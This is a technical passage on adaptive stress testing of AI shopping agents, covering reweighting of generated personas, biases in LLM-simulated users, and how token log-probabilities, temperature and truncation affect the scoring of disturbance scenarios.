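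Other persona collections are skewed in different ways. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a bank of 743,010 generated personas who are younger, more educated and more comfortable with digital technology than a representative population, and many are students or technology workers. Tests of a shopping agent that draw on this bank could miss the customers who are most likely to misread a confirmation. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people from answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced more women, two Llama models produced more men, and GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, so a correction worked out for one model won't suit another.

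Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, separated the effect of the demographic mix from that of the details a model adds. They sampled 1,000 profiles per US state from the joint census distribution of age, sex, race and state. Six open models then added detail to these profiles at three increasing levels: measurable attributes such as income, chosen from fixed categories; subjective attributes such as political affiliation; and free-form life stories. This produced about a million personas, and language models then answered questions as those people.

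When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and cast their votes, the bare census profiles gave results closest to those of the actual 2024 presidential election. Each addition to the profiles moved the simulated electorate to the left, until every state voted Democratic. The drift was similar for 2016 and 2020, whose results were presumably in the training text. One model, Yi-34B, leaned to the right.

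In the same experiment, as the models wrote more of the persona, the simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one without the environmental features. Li and colleagues had no human answers to this question, so the result shows that preferences shifted but not how far they were from real people's. But a tester looking for overspending in a marketplace should worry about any persona format that changes what customers are willing to pay. The more detailed personas were also more cheerful, with many words such as "love" and "proud" and hardly any mention of hardship.

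### Taking the shares from real data

The repair is to take π_k from real records and use the language model only for P(x | k, s). A marketplace's own customer records are the best source, since a census counts residents rather than shoppers. In the search, the tester simply puts the real share into the score. If the tester already has a set of generated customers and wants to estimate a rate from it, each one gets the weight

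$$w_k=\frac{\text{real share of type } k}{\text{generated share of type } k}.$$

A type that makes up 12% of generated customers and 2% of real ones gets a weight of 2/12, or 1/6. In the invented example below, the last two columns show the chance that a customer repeats an order, multiplied by the type's generated share in the first and its real share in the second.

| Type | Generated share | Real share | Weight | Chance of repeating an order | With generated share | With real share |
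|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology worker | 12% | 2% | 1/6 | 2% | 0.24% | 0.04% |
| Retired | 4% | 20% | 5 | 3% | 0.12% | 0.60% |
| Everyone else | 84% | 78% | 0.93 | 1% | 0.84% | 0.78% |
| All customers | 100% | 100% | | | 1.20% | 1.42% |

The overall rate changes only from 1.20% to 1.42%, but the comparison between types changes much more. With the generated shares, a repeated order is twice as likely to come from a technology worker as from a retired person, whereas with the real shares it is 15 times as likely to come from the retired person. "Everyone else" ranks first in both columns mainly because it is such a broad type, which is again the effect of coarse and fine divisions.

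Weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted customers that would be about as informative. To calculate it, the tester adds up the weights, squares the total, and divides the result by what the weights add up to when each is squared first. For 1,000 generated customers in these proportions it is 579, because 40 retired personas represent a fifth of the market. Generating more retired personas usually takes little compute and is better than giving a few of them large weights.

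Often the tester knows only the marginals, which are the totals for each attribute separately, such as the share of each age group and each region. Raking adjusts the weights to fit these marginals. It scales the weights to match the age groups, then scales them to match the regions. The second step disturbs the ages a little, so the cycle repeats until both fit. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, tried raking on a million Korean personas released by Nvidia. A statistical model had drawn the personas' attributes, and a language model had written only the descriptions.

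Song and Hong measured the total variation distance between the personas and the population register of April 2026, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For sex, age group and province together, the distance was 0.0181, so no subgroup's share was off by more than 1.81 percentage points. Raking cut the distance to 0.0073 with weights between 0.91 and 1.09. Even before raking, the personas matched the population far better than the model-generated people in the audits did, probably because their attributes came from official statistics. The distance before raking depended on the register's date, ranging from 0.0075 to 0.0222 across 19 months. A marketplace's customers may change faster than a country's residents, for instance before a holiday, so the tester should recompute the weights for the period under test.

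Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) weight personas by personality instead of demographics in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*. They built 160,000 personas from blog, Reddit and Twitter posts, had a model answer a personality questionnaire as each one, and compared the answers with those of a million people. For each persona, they estimated the ratio of its answers' frequency among humans to their frequency among personas. They kept the 70% with the highest ratios and sampled from these, favouring those whose answers were closest to the human ones. They report that this substantially reduced the mismatch with human data.

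Their method has a drawback for stress testing, which is that it adjusts the mix of people and the behaviour of each type at once, because the answers come from the model. If simulated pensioners are too agreeable, the procedure can compensate by selecting unusually disagreeable ones. The questionnaire totals then look right, but a pensioner's sampling weight no longer reflects how common pensioners are.

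### Missing types and wrong correlations

Reweighting cannot restore a type of persona that the generator never produced. If every truck driver in the sample is a man, the weight for women who drive trucks would require dividing by zero. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that stress tests should aim to cover all possible traits, because rare users often cause the critical failures. They also argue that a tester can later resample a population with full coverage to any target proportions.

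An evolutionary search rewrote the program that generates personas, favoring versions whose personas gave widely spread answers. On new questionnaires, the best program scored 0.82 for coverage, against 0.73 for personas drawn from an Nvidia set based on US statistics. The two steps fit adaptive stress testing well, because the stress test's search needs access to rare customers and the share π_k keeps them from being treated as common. But the second step needs a real count for each type of customer, and there may be no count for the strangest ones.

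Raking also leaves wrong correlations in place. Suppose 20% of real customers are retired, 30% are unsure with technology, and 12% are both. If a generator assigns the two attributes independently, only 6% of its customers will have both after raking matches the two totals. These customers are the most likely to repeat an order, but they get half their true weight even though every published total matches. Detecting the error requires a joint count of the two attributes.

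The Korean personas have this defect. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) found that they closely matched official figures for age, sex and province. But their documentation states that sex, education and field of study influence occupation independently. In male-dominated occupations, the share of women was two to three times the official figure, and the link between field of study and occupation was much too weak. The set also spreads military service almost evenly over age groups, though Korea conscripts young men.

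Simulated answers show the same problem as attributes. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys, and measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one. A score of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as a second human sample would. On the World Values Survey, the models scored 1.20 to 1.28. Adjusting the answers to match the human totals for each question lowered the scores to between 1.13 and 1.15. A simple statistical model with correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04, although it had the advantage of being fitted to the same respondents.

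### Behaviour within a type

The largest errors may lie in the second factor, which persona weights don't change. Li and colleagues' electorate produced wrong results even though it started with the right age, sex, race and state. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this directly with GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions. With personas drawn from the general population, the total variation distance from the human answers was 0.46. Personas that copied the demographics of the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48.

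The answers varied too little. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and in 57% of cases all 50 answers were identical. In simpler tasks, where the prompt stated the probabilities to sample from, the log-probabilities of the two most likely answers sometimes differed by more than 14 nats. Two actions with true probabilities of 70% and 30% should differ by only 0.85 nats. An error of this size in P(x | k, s) would outweigh any plausible correction to π_k.

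Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the same uniformity against real people. They built 14,000 personas, each from one European Social Survey respondent, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The attributes in the persona explained 19% of the variance in the humans' answers. The variance due to the persona was 2.4 times as large in answers simulated with GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times as large with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a model answered the same question repeatedly as the same persona, its answers showed only 12% of the variance found among real people with the same attributes.

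Assuming that behaviour within a type follows a bell curve gives a rough estimate of the effect on log-probabilities. With 12% of the human variance, simulated customers would have about a third of the human standard deviation. An action two standard deviations above the human average, which about 2.3% of people exceed, would then be 5.8 standard deviations above the average for simulated customers. The model would give such behaviour a probability of about 4 in a billion, which is 15.6 nats too low. Real answers don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the model would clearly still underestimate such behaviour, so the search would overlook ordinary people who act a little out of character.

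Tests of customer-service agents point to a similar gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulators on a standard benchmark. The simulated users made the tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas the real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. Post-training, which also makes hostile characters harder to simulate, probably contributes to this gap.

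*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a less uniform error on the retail part of the same benchmark, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, and they exposed different failures than real users did. Switching the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

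Models are better at predicting differences between groups. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained an open model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. The trained model predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did about as well as the trained model, without that training. This is compatible with the other results, because a model can correctly predict that retired customers repeat orders more often than students and still make all retired customers behave alike.

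Where a marketplace has transcripts, the tester can therefore count coarse actions for each type, such as repeating, cancelling or disputing an order, and leave only the wording to the language model. Without transcripts, asking the model for the distribution gives a better guess than role-play. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o state how the population's answers would divide, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.22. They did this for the population as a whole, so a tester who asks about each type separately still needs some human data as a check. A second model can't replace that data. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that simulators can agree because they share the same bias, and that correcting it takes answers from real people.

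## Turning token probabilities into a score for one scenario

Given a neutral scoring context, the language model returns a log-probability for each token of a scenario, but the reward in adaptive stress testing uses one number for the whole disturbance, log p(x | s). The tester can add up the token log-probabilities or average them, and the two methods can rank the same texts in opposite orders.

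### Total or average

Suppose a tester describes one payment outage in two texts. The short text has 12 tokens and a total log-probability of −24 nats, and the long text has 60 tokens and a total of −90 nats. The short text scores 66 nats higher on the total, but the long text scores higher on the average, at −1.5 nats per token against −2.0. Both differences come from how the texts are written, because the outage is the same.

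The total log-probability falls with length because each token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. In the marketplace, a late reply (1 round in 20) is 50 times as likely as a revised paid order (1 in 1,000), a difference of 3.9 nats. At −1.5 nats per token, three extra words in the late reply's description can outweigh that difference.

*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows both errors in sorting questions by topic. Ranking the topic labels by total probability made Llama 3.1 8B choose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging removed that bias but made the model choose "Business & Finance" too often. The word "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", so it raises the label's average but is not evidence that the label fits the question.

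Longer texts contain more of these easy tokens. *LBR* (2026), which studies language models that recommend products, found that dividing by length can therefore bias recommendations towards items with long names. A token's position also affects its log-probability. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), the average log-probability of generated tokens rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth. If a 60-token scenario followed that trend, its average would be about 0.2 nats higher than that of its first 20 tokens, regardless of what it described. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports the same trend and attributes it to the model's growing confidence as a response continues.

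The average log-probability also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models both assign a text a total log-probability of −90 nats, but one splits it into 60 tokens and the other into 75, the averages are −1.5 and −1.2. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) describes how evaluation software corrects for this by dividing the total by the number of bytes instead. This makes scores from different models comparable, but predictable stretches of text still raise the average.

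Averaging the token log-probabilities causes a further problem in adaptive stress testing, where the rewards of a run should add up to its log-probability. A sum of per-token averages isn't the logarithm of any probability. The total over all tokens is therefore the right choice when the text itself is the disturbance, as with a message from a selling agent that runs on the scoring model. When the disturbance is an event, the total is still a log-probability, but only of one particular description of the event.

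### One event, many wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains why the probability of one description can be misleading. A language model divides its probability among all possible strings, so different wordings of one idea compete for it. This lowers the score of any single wording, most of all for ideas with many common wordings. For example, a model asked what a person should use to submerge themselves in water may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If the listed options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" but not "bathtub", the correct answer, "whirlpool bath", may then score below "puddle".

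In another of their examples, GPT-3 scores endings to "The bar closed because". It gives "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the sentence and scored "the bar closed" after each of the two times. Both versions then scored about −12, because the model was scoring the same words each time.

Most texts can't be reversed so easily, so they propose a correction called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It divides the probability of an answer y after the question x by its probability after a short, neutral phrase from the same kind of text:

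$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x,y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

In the bar example, the neutral phrase is "because". An awkward wording has a low probability after both the full prompt and the neutral phrase, so the effect of its awkwardness largely cancels. Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on up to 16 multiple-choice data sets, and the correction was best or joint best on more than 60% of them at every model size. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on a set of school science questions from 33% to 58%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 58% to 54%, while scoring by the per-token average gave 77%.

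Later work weakened this explanation. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of its probability a model puts on the listed answers. When the prompt listed the answers with letters and included one solved example, the share came close to 100% for all six models, which left almost no room for competition. If competition had been the main cause of errors, accuracy should have risen too. It did for the two strongest models, but GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which had no training beyond text prediction, were most accurate when the share was lowest. Holtzman and colleagues' correction helped when the prompt did not list the answers, but it generally made the two strongest models worse.

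Even where the correction works, it removes information that a stress test needs. It measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, so it deliberately removes how common the answer is in general. That suits multiple choice, where exactly one listed answer is right and the score only has to rank it first. In a stress test, suppose a late reply has a probability of 0.05 both in the current state and in ordinary operation, while a revised paid order has risen from 0.001 to 0.002. The ratios are 1 and 2, so the correction ranks the revised order first, although the late reply is 25 times as likely. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly note that in quizzes the correction lowers the scores of answers that fit many questions. They also note that the ratios are not a probability distribution and can exceed 1.

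The ratio can still help a tester who already knows how common an event is. If the same sentence y reports the event in an ordinary log s₀ and in the current log s, then

$$P(e\mid s)\approx P(e\mid s_0)\,\frac{P(y\mid s)}{P(y\mid s_0)}.$$

Suppose payment failures occur in 1 round in 100, and the sentence reporting one has a log probability of −24 in the ordinary event log and −22.6 after an entry about slow card payments. The difference of 1.4 nats is a factor of about 4, so the estimated failure rate after that entry is about 4 in 100. The base rate comes from records, and the language model is used only to adjust it to the state. The estimate assumes that people would be equally likely to report a failure, and to use those words, in both situations.

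### Adding up the wordings

A more direct repair is to give the probability to the event instead of the sentence. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) defines the probability of a concept as the sum over all strings that express it. If W(e) is the set of complete texts that report event e, then

$$P_{\text{text}}(e\mid s)=\sum_{w\in W(e)}P(w\mid s).$$

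Each probability in the sum must be for a complete text. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a text begins with certain words from the probability that it consists of exactly those words, which includes the model's probability of stopping there. Without the stopping probability, the sum would count "card payments are failing again" twice, because the probability that a text begins with "card payments are failing" already includes it.

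The tester can have a model write paraphrases, score each one in the neutral context and add the probabilities. If 200 paraphrases of the outage each score −24 nats, the log of their summed probability is −18.7 nats. Adding the 60-token version does not visibly change the total, because its log-probability is 66 nats lower. But there are far more possible long texts than short ones, and together the long ones may hold much of the probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the full set of equivalent wordings is rarely known, so the sum is only a lower bound. The shortfall can differ between an outage and a revised order, so the sums can still rank them wrongly.

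Importance sampling can correct for the missing texts if the tester knows the probability q(w) that the paraphrasing model writes each text w. The average of P(w | s)/q(w) over many paraphrases then estimates the whole sum, provided the paraphrasing model can produce every wording and never changes the event. A few paraphrases with very large ratios may dominate the average.

The tester also has to decide which texts to include in the sum. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases usually carry slightly different information, so we shouldn't expect a model to give them equal probabilities. For example, "card payments are failing" could describe a two-minute outage as well as the hour-long one in "the payment service rejects all cards for the next hour." If the tester adds the first text's probability to the sum for the second, the score for an hour-long outage will include the probability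 of much shorter ones.

The tester can also estimate event probabilities without token probabilities, by sampling many continuations of the operations log, grouping them by meaning and counting how many include each event. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework* recommends this kind of estimate because token probabilities are not always available for commercial models. Rare events require many samples. An estimate with a relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 occurrences, so an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 requires about 100,000 sampled texts, and the tester has to repeat the sampling for each new state. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that automatic grouping by meaning is noisy.

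*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) fixes the groups of answers in advance. In a medical example, "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both stand for an urgent case. Their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15 under one prompt and 0.20 and 0.40 under another, so the group's total is 0.60 under both. Dixon keeps the probability of all other answers as a separate remainder, then fits a correction that maps the summed probabilities to known true probabilities.

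Before that last step, the spread of the model's probabilities over its possible answers had a correlation of about zero with the true uncertainty in simulated cases with exactly known probabilities. After the correction, the correlation was 0.74 on cases that Dixon had not used for fitting. A tester who only adds up the probabilities of different wordings should therefore not assume that the sums are right. The corrected estimates mostly stayed within the allowed margin when the prompt was reworded, but presenting the evidence before the definitions moved them beyond it in 29% of trials with one model and 19% with the other. The tester should therefore keep the order of information in the scoring context fixed.

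### Fixed templates

The tester can allow only one wording for each scenario instead of covering them all. Each scenario then fills in a few slots in the same sentence, such as "At 14:00 the [service] had [fault] for [duration]".

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a string's probability as a mixture of how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the string expresses it grammatically. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. Linguists studying grammar therefore compare sentences with nearly the same message. By the same reasoning, a tester who wants to compare messages should hold the form constant.

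A template takes almost no extra work, and most of the wording cancels when the tester compares two scenarios, except for the words in the slots. "Outage" is more common than "settlement mismatch" and has fewer tokens, and the words after a slot become more or less predictable depending on what fills it. The fixed words also lower every scenario's score by a roughly constant amount, which penalizes runs with many disturbances.

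### Structured fields

The tester can avoid scoring a sentence by describing each disturbance as a short record with structured fields for what happens, who is affected, when, and how severely. Each field has a closed list of options, and the model assigns a probability to each option, conditional on the state and the fields already filled in. The record's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the chosen options.

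Each option should have a one-token code, such as a letter, so that the option's length and vocabulary don't affect its score. The context can be an operations log that starts with a key to the codes, followed by earlier entries in the same format. The tester reads the model's probability for each code as the next entry and divides it by the sum over all the codes. Asking "Which of these is most likely?" would instead give the response distribution that Wagner and Abend describe. The model also favors some letters over others, so the tester should shuffle which code stands for which option and average the results.

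In the marketplace, a record for one round might look like this, with invented probabilities.

| Field | Options and their probabilities | Chosen option | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Nothing unusual 0.934, best seller replies late 0.05, payment service fails 0.01, customer revises a paid order 0.001, anything else 0.005 | Payment service fails | −4.6 |
| Who is affected | All cards 0.5, one bank's cards 0.4, one customer 0.1 | All cards | −0.7 |
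| When | Before payment 0.7, between payment and confirmation 0.2, after confirmation 0.1 | Between payment and confirmation | −1.6 |
| How severe | Under 5 minutes 0.6, 5 to 60 minutes 0.3, over an hour 0.1 | 5 to 60 minutes | −1.2 |

The total is −8.1 nats, which corresponds to about 3 rounds in 10,000. A language model can then write the notice that the buying agents receive, and the score stays at −8.1 whether the notice takes 12 tokens or 60. However, if the agents fail with only some wordings, the wording is a disturbance too.

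The probabilities for a field's options must come from a single question that lists them all. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, took 160 items for which exactly one of three labels was true, and asked about each label separately. The three probabilities of "yes" should have summed to 1. Their average sum was 1.14 for Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, and 0.71 for the first-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B. When one question offered all three labels, the probabilities summed to 1 by construction. The two formats also gave the same label different probabilities, by 0.09 on average for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen, and rescaling the separate answers to sum to 1 did not make the formats agree. A tester therefore shouldn't use yes-or-no questions for some fields and lists for others.

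Combining fields assumes that the model's conditional probabilities are consistent with each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested this by asking seven recent models for the probability of an event directly and again in parts, through an unstated cause that they had to infer from records. The two results differed by an average of 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For a rare event, a gap of 0.37 changes the probability by a factor of about 1.4. On the hardest items, which described the evidence only in words and linked several claims, Haiku's gap averaged 0.80, a factor of 2.2. The models stated these probabilities as numbers in their answers, so the gaps may differ for token probabilities, but the same check works for fields. The tester can ask for the probability of an hour-long outage directly and compare it with the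 sum over the other fields. In every model that Potash tested, larger gaps were associated with larger errors, so a large gap suggests that the estimates are unreliable even when nobody knows the true probability.

Closed lists also have drawbacks. The search can't find an event that is not on the list, and splitting an option lowers the score of each part, just as it did for types of customer. The probability of the "anything else" option shows how much the list leaves out. In the table, this option is five times as likely as a revised paid order, which suggests that the list needs more options. The tester should keep this probability in the score instead of spreading it over the other options, because rescaling can magnify measurement errors. Dixon proves that when these errors add up to 0.03, rescaling can turn them into an error of at most 0.075 if the listed options hold 80% of the probability,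 but up to 0.30 if they hold only 20%.

The model's probabilities for the fields still come from text, so they carry reporting bias. But a company may have counted how often a field such as "payment service fails" is true, whereas nobody has such counts for a whole sentence. If incident records show a failure in 1 round in 100, the tester can enter 0.01 and use the model only for the fields without records.

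### Why detail must lower the score

Searches often work by editing a scenario, and many edits add detail. Suppose the tester adds "because its security certificate has expired" to the 12-token description of the outage. Only some outages have that cause, so the new event can't be more probable than the old one. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). People often break it when a detail makes a story more convincing. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) recounts experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which most participants, including some with statistical training, ranked a combination of two statements as more probable than one of them alone.

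The average log-probability per token breaks the rule just as easily. If the new clause has 8 tokens and a log-probability of −8 nats, the total falls from −24 to −32, but the average rises from −2.0 to −1.6. The average rises whenever the added tokens are, on average, more predictable than the existing ones, so a search that maximises it can improve its score by padding the text with predictable words. *ASTPrompter* has this weakness because it rewards low perplexity.

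Adding the detail lowers the total here, as it should, but by too much. If an expired certificate causes 1 outage in 20, naming that cause should lower the event's log-probability by 3 nats. The other 5 nats come from the choice of words. The total is certain to fall only when the tester adds words at the end and scores both texts as beginnings, leaving out the probability that the text stops there. Suppose log entries nearly always give a cause, so the model gives the short entry a 1 in 5,000 chance of stopping where it does and the long one a 90% chance. As complete texts they score −32.5 and −32.1, so the more detailed text scores higher. Adding a detail in the middle of a sentence can also raise the total, because it changes the probabilities of all the words that follow.

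Models violate the conjunction rule less often when asked to state probabilities. On 50 test items in English, *OptimismBench* (2026) found no violations by Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, and violation rates of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large.

Structured fields can't violate the rule, because each new field multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. If the tester adds a field for the cause and gives an expired certificate a probability of 0.05, the score of the record in the table falls from −8.1 to −11.1 nats. If the cause doesn't affect the buying agents, the tester can sum the probabilities over all causes, which brings the score back to −8.1.

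## How sampling temperature and truncation change the probabilities

Every score so far has used the probabilities as the model computes them. Before sampling a token, most software alters them by applying a temperature and often by removing improbable tokens. Both changes tend to make the text more coherent, but a tester who uses the altered probabilities in the reward may rank failures differently or assign some of them zero probability.

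### Temperature on one token

Let p(v) be the model's probability for token v as the next one. A temperature T replaces it with

$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. Lower values, or cooling, shift probability towards the likeliest tokens until, near zero, the single most probable token has all of it. High values make the tokens almost equally likely.

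In the record from the previous section, a late reply had a probability of 0.05, a payment failure 0.01 and a revised paid order 0.001. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives about 0.0029, 0.00011 and 0.0000011. The late reply was 50 times as likely as the revised order and is now 2,500 times as likely. This is the same distortion as in the faulty Model B, which doubled every log-probability. The options stay in the same order because, as Mattei and Loureiro point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), temperature can never change that order at a single step.

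### Cooling each token or the whole text

When language model software generates a text of several tokens, it applies a temperature T to each token's distribution separately. Another method applies the temperature to the joint distribution, by raising the probability of every complete text to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.6 or *b* with probability 0.4. Ten continuations are equally likely after *a*, and only one is possible after *b*. In the marketplace, *a* could begin a seller's apology for a late reply, which can be worded many ways, and *b* could begin an automatic notice of a payment failure, which has fixed wording.

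| Text | Unmodified | Each token at 0.5 | Joint distribution at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and its only continuation | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Each text that begins with a | 0.06 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| All ten texts that begin with a | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

Token-by-token cooling squares 0.6 and 0.4, so b's probability becomes 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.31. The ten continuations of a stay equally likely. Joint cooling squares the probabilities of the eleven complete texts. The ten that begin with a now add up to 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, while b has 0.16, so b's probability becomes 0.16/0.196, or 0.82.

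A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general relation. If q_T(w) is the probability of text w under token-by-token cooling, then

$$q_T(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\prod_i Z_i},\qquad Z_i=\sum_u p(u\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})^{1/T}.$$

Joint cooling uses the same divisor for every text, but the divisor in token-by-token cooling depends on the text. At T = 0.5, Z_i is close to 1 where the next token is nearly certain and 0.1 where ten tokens are equally likely. Token-by-token cooling therefore favours texts with many positions where several next tokens are plausible, compared with joint cooling.

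This can reverse a ranking. If a had two equally likely continuations instead of ten, each would have an unmodified probability of 0.30, below b's 0.40. Token-by-token cooling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise each to 0.35 and lower b to 0.31. A tester using these scores to search for the most likely failure would report the wrong one, even though the model's unmodified probabilities were right.

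*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) shows the same effect with three instructions that each have a probability of 0.3, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". The first two start with "tap", so that token has a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, each "tap" instruction becomes twice as likely as "close door". The same would happen to a payment outage and a double charge if both descriptions began with "payment" and the description of a late reply did not.

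Joint cooling preserves the probability ranking of single texts but can reverse the ranking of events. In the table, the late reply is the more likely event, with probability 0.60, but joint cooling reduces this to 0.18 because the probability is spread over ten wordings. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the general tendency of joint cooling to favour tokens with a few likely continuations, while token-by-token cooling favours tokens with many unlikely ones. Joint cooling is unnecessary for ranking single texts because the unmodified log-probabilities give the same order. Over several rounds, it can make the ranking worse because the rescaling constant for each disturbance depends on the state. A tester who only needs a ranking should therefore leave the temperature at 1 when scoring.

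Joint cooling is also very hard to compute. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains that the exact probability of the next token requires a sum over all possible continuations. This is easy in the two-path example, where each first token's squared probability is multiplied by the sum of its continuations' squared probabilities, which is 0.1 for a and 1 for b. A 60-token scenario has far too many continuations to sum over. Shih and colleagues avoid the sum by training a model to approximate the jointly cooled distribution, with more weight on texts that are likely under the original model.

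Other researchers have tried to sample from the jointly cooled distribution, which they call the power distribution, because it seems to improve a model's reasoning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that three such methods do not reach this distribution with realistic amounts of computing. One method generates 64 texts in parallel and periodically copies those with the highest weights. At a temperature of 0.25, its effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings. In practice, the methods mainly keep the most likely candidates. That could help someone find likely texts, but a scenario's frequency among the samples is not its probability at any known temperature.

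Lowering the temperature can make text more varied, contrary to common belief. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model of two-token texts in which, over part of the temperature range, lowering the temperature at each token raises the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the texts are. The slightly more likely first token leaves a nearly even choice for the second, while the other first token almost determines it. A lower temperature favours the first token that leaves the second uncertain. The effect is small in their example, and they leave open how much it matters for real models.

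### Truncation

Truncation removes the least probable tokens at each step. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, such as 0.95. If S is the set that remains, the new probabilities are

$$q(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}p(u)} & \text{if } v\in S\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

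Truncation and temperature can remove disturbances from a stress test, as the first field of the marketplace record shows. "Nothing unusual" has a probability of 0.934 and a late reply 0.05, for a total of 0.984. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only these two options, so payment failures never occur in the simulation. A top-p of 0.99 restores payment failures but still excludes the revised order. If the software also applies a temperature of 0.5 first, "nothing unusual" rises to 0.997 and becomes the only option, so the agents never meet a disturbance, however many rounds the tester runs.

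In free text, truncation makes an event impossible only if every description of it contains an excluded token. But the total probability lost to truncation grows with the length of the text. If the remaining tokens hold 97% of the probability at each step, a 100-token text drawn from the full model has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of containing no excluded token. Truncation therefore rules out texts that hold about 95% of the full model's probability.

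Truncation also changes the relative scores of the texts that remain possible, because it raises each kept token's probability by a factor that depends on how much probability it removes at that step. With a top-p of 0.95, the factor is at most 1/0.95, which adds about 0.05 nats to the token's log probability. Over 200 tokens, this could still raise one text's score by up to about 10 nats more than another's of the same length. Top-k has no such limit, because the k most probable tokens may have a very small total probability when many continuations are possible.

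Truncation gives excluded texts a probability of zero. Importance weights divide the full probability by the truncated one, so they are undefined for these texts. Reweighting therefore can't restore scenarios that the generator never produces.

### Which probability to record

Model software can return a token's unmodified log-probability or the modified one from the distribution it sampled from, after temperature and truncation. The unmodified value is the better default for scoring a scenario. A tester should store it with the model version and sampling settings, and also store the modified value if the model itself is the source of the disturbance.

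vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns unmodified log-probabilities by default. A setting called logprobs-mode switches to values after temperature, top-k and top-p. The program can also return log-probabilities for the tokens of a prompt, which a tester needs in order to score a scenario that another model or a person has written.

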